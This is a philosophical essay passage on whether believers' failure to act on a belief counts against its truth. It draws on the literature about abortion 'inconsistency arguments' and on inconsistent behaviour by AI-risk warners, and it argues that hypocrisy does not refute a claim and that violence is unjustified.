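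A critic who says "quit your job" to someone who expects an AI catastrophe may be asking why she doesn't stop working and enjoy the time she has left. Quitting for that reason makes sense only if she is nearly sure that the end is close. Or the critic may be asking why she still works for an AI company. Staff who stay have given reasons that don't depend on doubting the danger, including that somebody else would take their place. Many sincere people accept those reasons, whether or not they are good, so staying is weak evidence of insincerity.

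Leaving can be stronger evidence about sincerity than staying. Suppose that 10% of sincere employees and 5% of insincere ones resign in a given year, and a critic is 80% confident that a particular employee is sincere. If she stays, the critic's confidence should fall to 79%, but if she resigns, it should rise to 89%. How someone leaves also matters: Coxon left before his Anthropic shares vested, which is hard to explain if he was only pretending to be afraid.

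## If believers do not live by a belief, does that count against its truth?

If a fair test showed that none of the people who warn about AI believe their own warnings, they would lose their reputation for honesty, but AI would be just as dangerous. Yet people often infer that a belief is false because those who profess it don't live by it. Philosophers have argued about this inference at length in the debate over abortion, because critics accuse opponents of abortion of ignoring embryos that die in other ways.

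### Ord's "scourge"

Many opponents of abortion hold that an embryo has the same moral status as an adult from the moment of conception, so that its life matters as much as anybody's. The philosopher Toby Ord (2008), in *The scourge*, draws an unwelcome conclusion from this claim. He imagines a terrible new disease that kills more than half of all people, most of them very young. Society would have to fight it, even if other projects had to wait. If embryos have full moral status, Ord argues, we already face something like this disease:

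1. An embryo has the same moral status as an adult human.
2. More than 60% of all embryos die naturally, many of them before anyone knows of the pregnancy.
3. So natural embryo loss is one of humanity's worst problems, and we must do our utmost to prevent it, even at the expense of other urgent causes.

By his figures, natural embryo loss kills about 30 times as many as cancer. He expects few people to accept the conclusion, and thinks they should therefore give up the first premise.

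The 60% figure is uncertain. In *Early embryo mortality in natural human reproduction*, Gavin Jarvis reviewed published estimates of total loss, which ranged from 46% to 90%, and thought some of them implausible. If 90% of embryos died, a couple would have at most a 10% chance each month of conceiving a child who would be born alive. Jarvis's own estimate is 40–60%. With about 140 million births a year, that means between 93 million and 210 million embryos die annually. Even the lower figure exceeds the roughly 60 million annual deaths after birth, so Jarvis's correction does not undermine Ord's argument.

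Others have argued more directly that embryos can't matter much if so many die. *Misjudging early embryo mortality in natural human reproduction* quotes a 1983 report by an ethics committee of Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, which found it "morally unconvincing to claim absolute inviolability" for an organism that so often dies naturally. This argument is weak because for most of history nearly half of all children died before they grew up, and their lives mattered no less.

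Ord relies instead on his readers' judgement of the conclusion, which doesn't depend on how opponents of abortion behave. If the Catholic Church spent its whole income on preventing miscarriages, someone who found the conclusion absurd would still find it absurd. But Ord also thinks the general lack of curiosity about embryo loss suggests that "few people really believe that full moral status begins at conception". The philosopher Amy Berg made a similar inference in 2017.

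### The dispute over inconsistency

Colgrove, Blackshaw and Rodger (2020), in *Prolife hypocrisy*, call reasoning of this kind an "inconsistency argument". A critic says what consistent opponents of abortion would do, observes that actual opponents don't do it, and concludes that they are inconsistent. Colgrove and his co-authors think such arguments fail and would hardly matter even if they succeeded. William Simkulet, who has made several of them, disagrees.

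Part of the dispute is about what else opponents of abortion believe. *Inconsistency arguments still do not matter* (Blackshaw, Colgrove and Rodger, 2021) notes that the leading cause of miscarriage is chromosomal abnormality, which doctors can't currently prevent. Someone who thinks most natural losses are unpreventable has good reason to concentrate on abortion. *The Moral Significance of Abortion Inconsistency Arguments* (Simkulet, 2021) answers with a comparison from Berg: AIDS was also untreatable at first, but researchers worked on it, and within a few decades it had become a manageable condition. Blackshaw and colleagues think it doesn't matter if opponents are wrong about prevention, because people who act on a mistaken belief are still consistent. That defence is more convincing for someone who has looked into the research and found little hope than for someone who has never wondered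 whether anything could be done.

Many opponents of abortion also think that killing is worse than letting someone die. *The Scourges* argues that the wrongness of killing has little to do with how bad death is for the victim, which gives opponents a reason to prevent abortions more urgently than miscarriages. Governments reason similarly when they spend more on catching a murderer than on preventing the same number of deaths from falls. *Why inconsistency arguments fail* (Blackshaw, Colgrove and Rodger, 2022) adds that people who relied on the distinction between killing and letting die would be wrong but not inconsistent if the distinction were mistaken.

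Simkulet replies that critics don't have to treat deaths from abortion and miscarriage as equally important. He thinks that if embryos matter, their natural deaths are tragic too, and that the apparent indifference of many opponents of abortion still needs a justification. They could meet this demand by doing more about miscarriage, whereas Ord's conclusion requires them to do almost everything in their power.

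The two sides also disagree about whether doing one good thing excuses people from doing another. Simkulet imagines that Jack has a spare sandwich and is in a room with a starving child. Jack keeps the sandwich and posts about the child online to raise awareness, and the child dies. Blackshaw and colleagues instead put Jack in a room with 100 needy children and only enough to save one. He saves one, and they think it would be unfair to say he didn't care about the others. Simkulet then puts 300 children in the room and has Jack insist that he sees only 100.

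The stories can't show which Jack is more like real opponents of abortion. BMJ's *Are prolifers hypocritical?* (2020) cites a research company's finding that American Christians are twice as likely to adopt as the general population. Blackshaw and colleagues also note that almost everyone who adopts frozen embryos opposes abortion. Simkulet cites the philosopher Rob Lovering's evidence that such altruism is rare. Both claims may be true, since most people who adopt embryos could be opponents of abortion even if hardly any opponents adopt one.

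Neither finding would show whether embryos have full moral status. Blackshaw and colleagues say that most opponents of abortion could be hypocrites and still be right. Simkulet replies, correctly, that contradictory beliefs can't all be true. If a man believes that every human death is tragic and also that some are not, at least one of those beliefs is false, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Simkulet accepts that an opponent could respond either by doing more for embryos or by no longer opposing abortion. And a man who believes that every human death is tragic but does nothing about most of them may have consistent beliefs and just be failing to live up to them.

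### Should opponents of abortion condone violence?

Some critics ask why people who think abortion is murder don't defend killing the doctors who perform it. *On anti-abortion violence* (Williams, 2021) describes an imaginary country where "doctors" in camps kill unwanted young children under sedation, and where peaceful protest has failed. Williams thinks almost everyone would allow rescuers to use force. He argues that if fetuses have the same moral status as those children, and women almost never have a right to end a pregnancy, then by similar reasoning anyone who isn't a pacifist should accept that violence against clinics is sometimes justified. He finds this result unacceptable and counts it against the strict anti-abortion view. But he thinks many defenders of abortion rights have the same problem, because they grant that a fetus becomes a person at some point before birth.

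Opponents of abortion have several replies. In *You Asked*, Carter says that some of them are pacifists, and that the rest have varied reasons for rejecting premeditated homicide even as a response to mass murder. An article in the Catholic magazine Commonweal appeals to the rule of law. Garrett Swasey, a police officer who opposed abortion, died in 2015 responding to a gunman at a clinic in Colorado. He had sworn to enforce the law, which permitted abortion and prohibited shooting people over it. Verdict's *Why Pro-Life and Pro-Animal Violence Are Immoral* (2015) suggests that what people would do in desperation is a poor guide to what is right. Starving people have killed and eaten others, but few of us would base a moral rule on that.

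Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *abortion and killing in defense of others* (2015) lists possible replies and finds them implausible, or at best restatements of the condition that defensive killing must be necessary. But that condition rules out many such killings, because a murdered doctor's patients can go to another doctor, and opponents of abortion can change the law peacefully. In 2022, after they had campaigned for almost fifty years, the US Supreme Court allowed states to ban abortion. Williams correctly objects that political change comes too late for fetuses at risk now, but this doesn't show that killing a doctor would save them.

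Stand to Reason's *killing abortionists* argues that even if every reply failed, the critic would have proved only that opponents of abortion are inconsistent, and nothing about whether abortion is right. After a gunman murdered the abortion doctor George Tiller in 2009, however, a Commonweal writer argued that people who think abortion is literally murder can't easily regard such a killing as intrinsically wrong. The writer saw this as a reason to back away from the belief.

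### Hypocrites can be right

Thomas Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal, but he owned more than 600 people during his life. He was a hypocrite if he believed what he wrote and insincere if he didn't, but neither possibility counts against human equality. The same is true of factual claims. A doctor who smokes is still correct when she warns her patients that smoking causes cancer. If a salesman predicts a flood he doesn't expect in order to sell pumps, the flood may still happen.

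Some people haven't noticed what their belief implies. Few people know how many embryos die, so their inaction may show only that they are unaware of it. Hershenov (2020) discusses the related suggestion that opponents of abortion are unaware of their own deepest moral commitments rather than hypocritical, and that a thought experiment may reveal those commitments. For example, most people would save a child rather than a tray of embryos if a laboratory were on fire and they could save only one.

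Anti-abortion philosophers usually agree, but say there may be reasons to save the child that have nothing to do with moral status. Crummett argues in *Is Abortion the Only Issue?* that if embryos can have full moral status and still be rescued last from a fire, their status alone doesn't make abortion the overriding political issue.

Insincerity does matter when the speaker's word is most of the evidence. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that the roof of a pit is about to fall, and then a miner comes up and says that it is. If an honest miner would give this warning 90% of the time when the roof is dangerous and 10% of the time when it is safe, you should now put the danger at about 32%. Then you learn that he wanted the day off and would have given the warning either way. You should go back to 5%, but no lower, because his warning is not evidence that the roof is dangerous or that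 it is safe.

If Anthropic's researchers turned out not to believe their own warnings, people who had relied on their word should become less worried. But anyone who had studied how AI models behave in tests, or had been persuaded by arguments they could check themselves, would still have that evidence.

### Moral rules and forecasts

An unacceptable implication can be a good reason to reject a moral claim. If lying is always wrong, you may not lie to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. Most people are more confident that you may lie to him than that lying is always wrong, so they reject the rule. Williams uses the same method, reflective equilibrium, in which philosophers adjust general principles and judgements about particular cases until the two fit together.

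How much such a judgement should lower someone's confidence depends on how certain the implication is. Suppose a woman is 95% sure that killing abortion doctors is wrong. If she is certain that the killing would be permissible if embryos had full moral status, she can't consistently give more than a 5% chance to their having it. If she thinks there is only a 60% chance that the implication holds, the limit rises to 45%, and if she thinks there is a 10% chance, it rises to 95%. Opponents of abortion who appeal to pacifism or the rule of law deny the implication, so they can condemn violence without becoming any less sure that embryos have full moral status.

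People's considered judgements can also be wrong. Many white Americans in Jefferson's day thought it absurd to free every slave at once, but that was no reason to doubt human equality. Ord later argued in *The Precipice* that we should care about people who may live millions of years from now. A sceptic could reject that because of what it seems to demand, just as Ord rejects full moral status for embryos. Rejecting an implication counts for more when people do so after learning the facts and thinking it over, especially if they gain nothing by it.

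The consequences version of "if you believed that, you would act" tries to refute a forecast in the same way. Yudkowsky calls this an appeal to consequences. He argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that if it worked, critics could know, without examining any machine, that either nothing can be more intelligent than a human brain or such a thing must be easy to control, even though they can't say which is true. Yudkowsky also denies that private violence could prevent extinction, but his objection to the inference would hold even if it could.

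Suppose that if a dam is cracked, the police will have to drag people from their homes. We would send an engineer to inspect the dam, because how terrible the evictions would be is no evidence that it is sound. We can judge the case of the murderer at the door just by thinking about it, because the story includes all the facts we need, but we can't find out whether the dam is cracked by thinking about evictions.

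Ord's argument contains both moral and factual claims. A reader who can't accept its conclusion may reject the claim that embryos have moral status, or that we must do our utmost for them, but not the number that die. Similarly, someone who is certain that nobody may firebomb an AI company has a reason to reject the principle that people must do whatever makes extinction less likely, but not to change his estimate of how likely extinction is.

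### Choosing words for a true warning

A critic can accept that a warning may be true but still ask the speaker to phrase it carefully because of what some listeners may do. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* defends plain language, at least about the force that governments might use. Yudkowsky cites a theory that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he took Britain's polite diplomatic language as conciliatory, and says a similar misunderstanding may have led Saddam Hussein to invade Kuwait in 1990. He also thought that people would make up a position for him if he didn't mention airstrikes, though some misquoted him even when he did.

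His examples support being precise, which is compatible with taking care. A precise warning makes clear how near the danger is and who should act. If Jacob Coxon's resignation message had included his later remark that current models are not intelligent enough to cause extinction, it would have been more precise and less likely to make a frightened reader think only days were left.

Some words also add an accusation. Someone who calls abortion murder claims that it kills a being with a full right to life, but he also implies that the doctors are murderers, although many of them sincerely believe they are doing nothing wrong. He can avoid the word without changing his view of embryos. Likewise, someone who fears AI can say that a company's product may kill everyone without suggesting that its staff want that to happen.

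A speaker can soften a warning so much that nobody acts on it. Officials who fear that news of a cracked dam will cause a panic should tell people which road to take instead of saying that the dam will probably hold.
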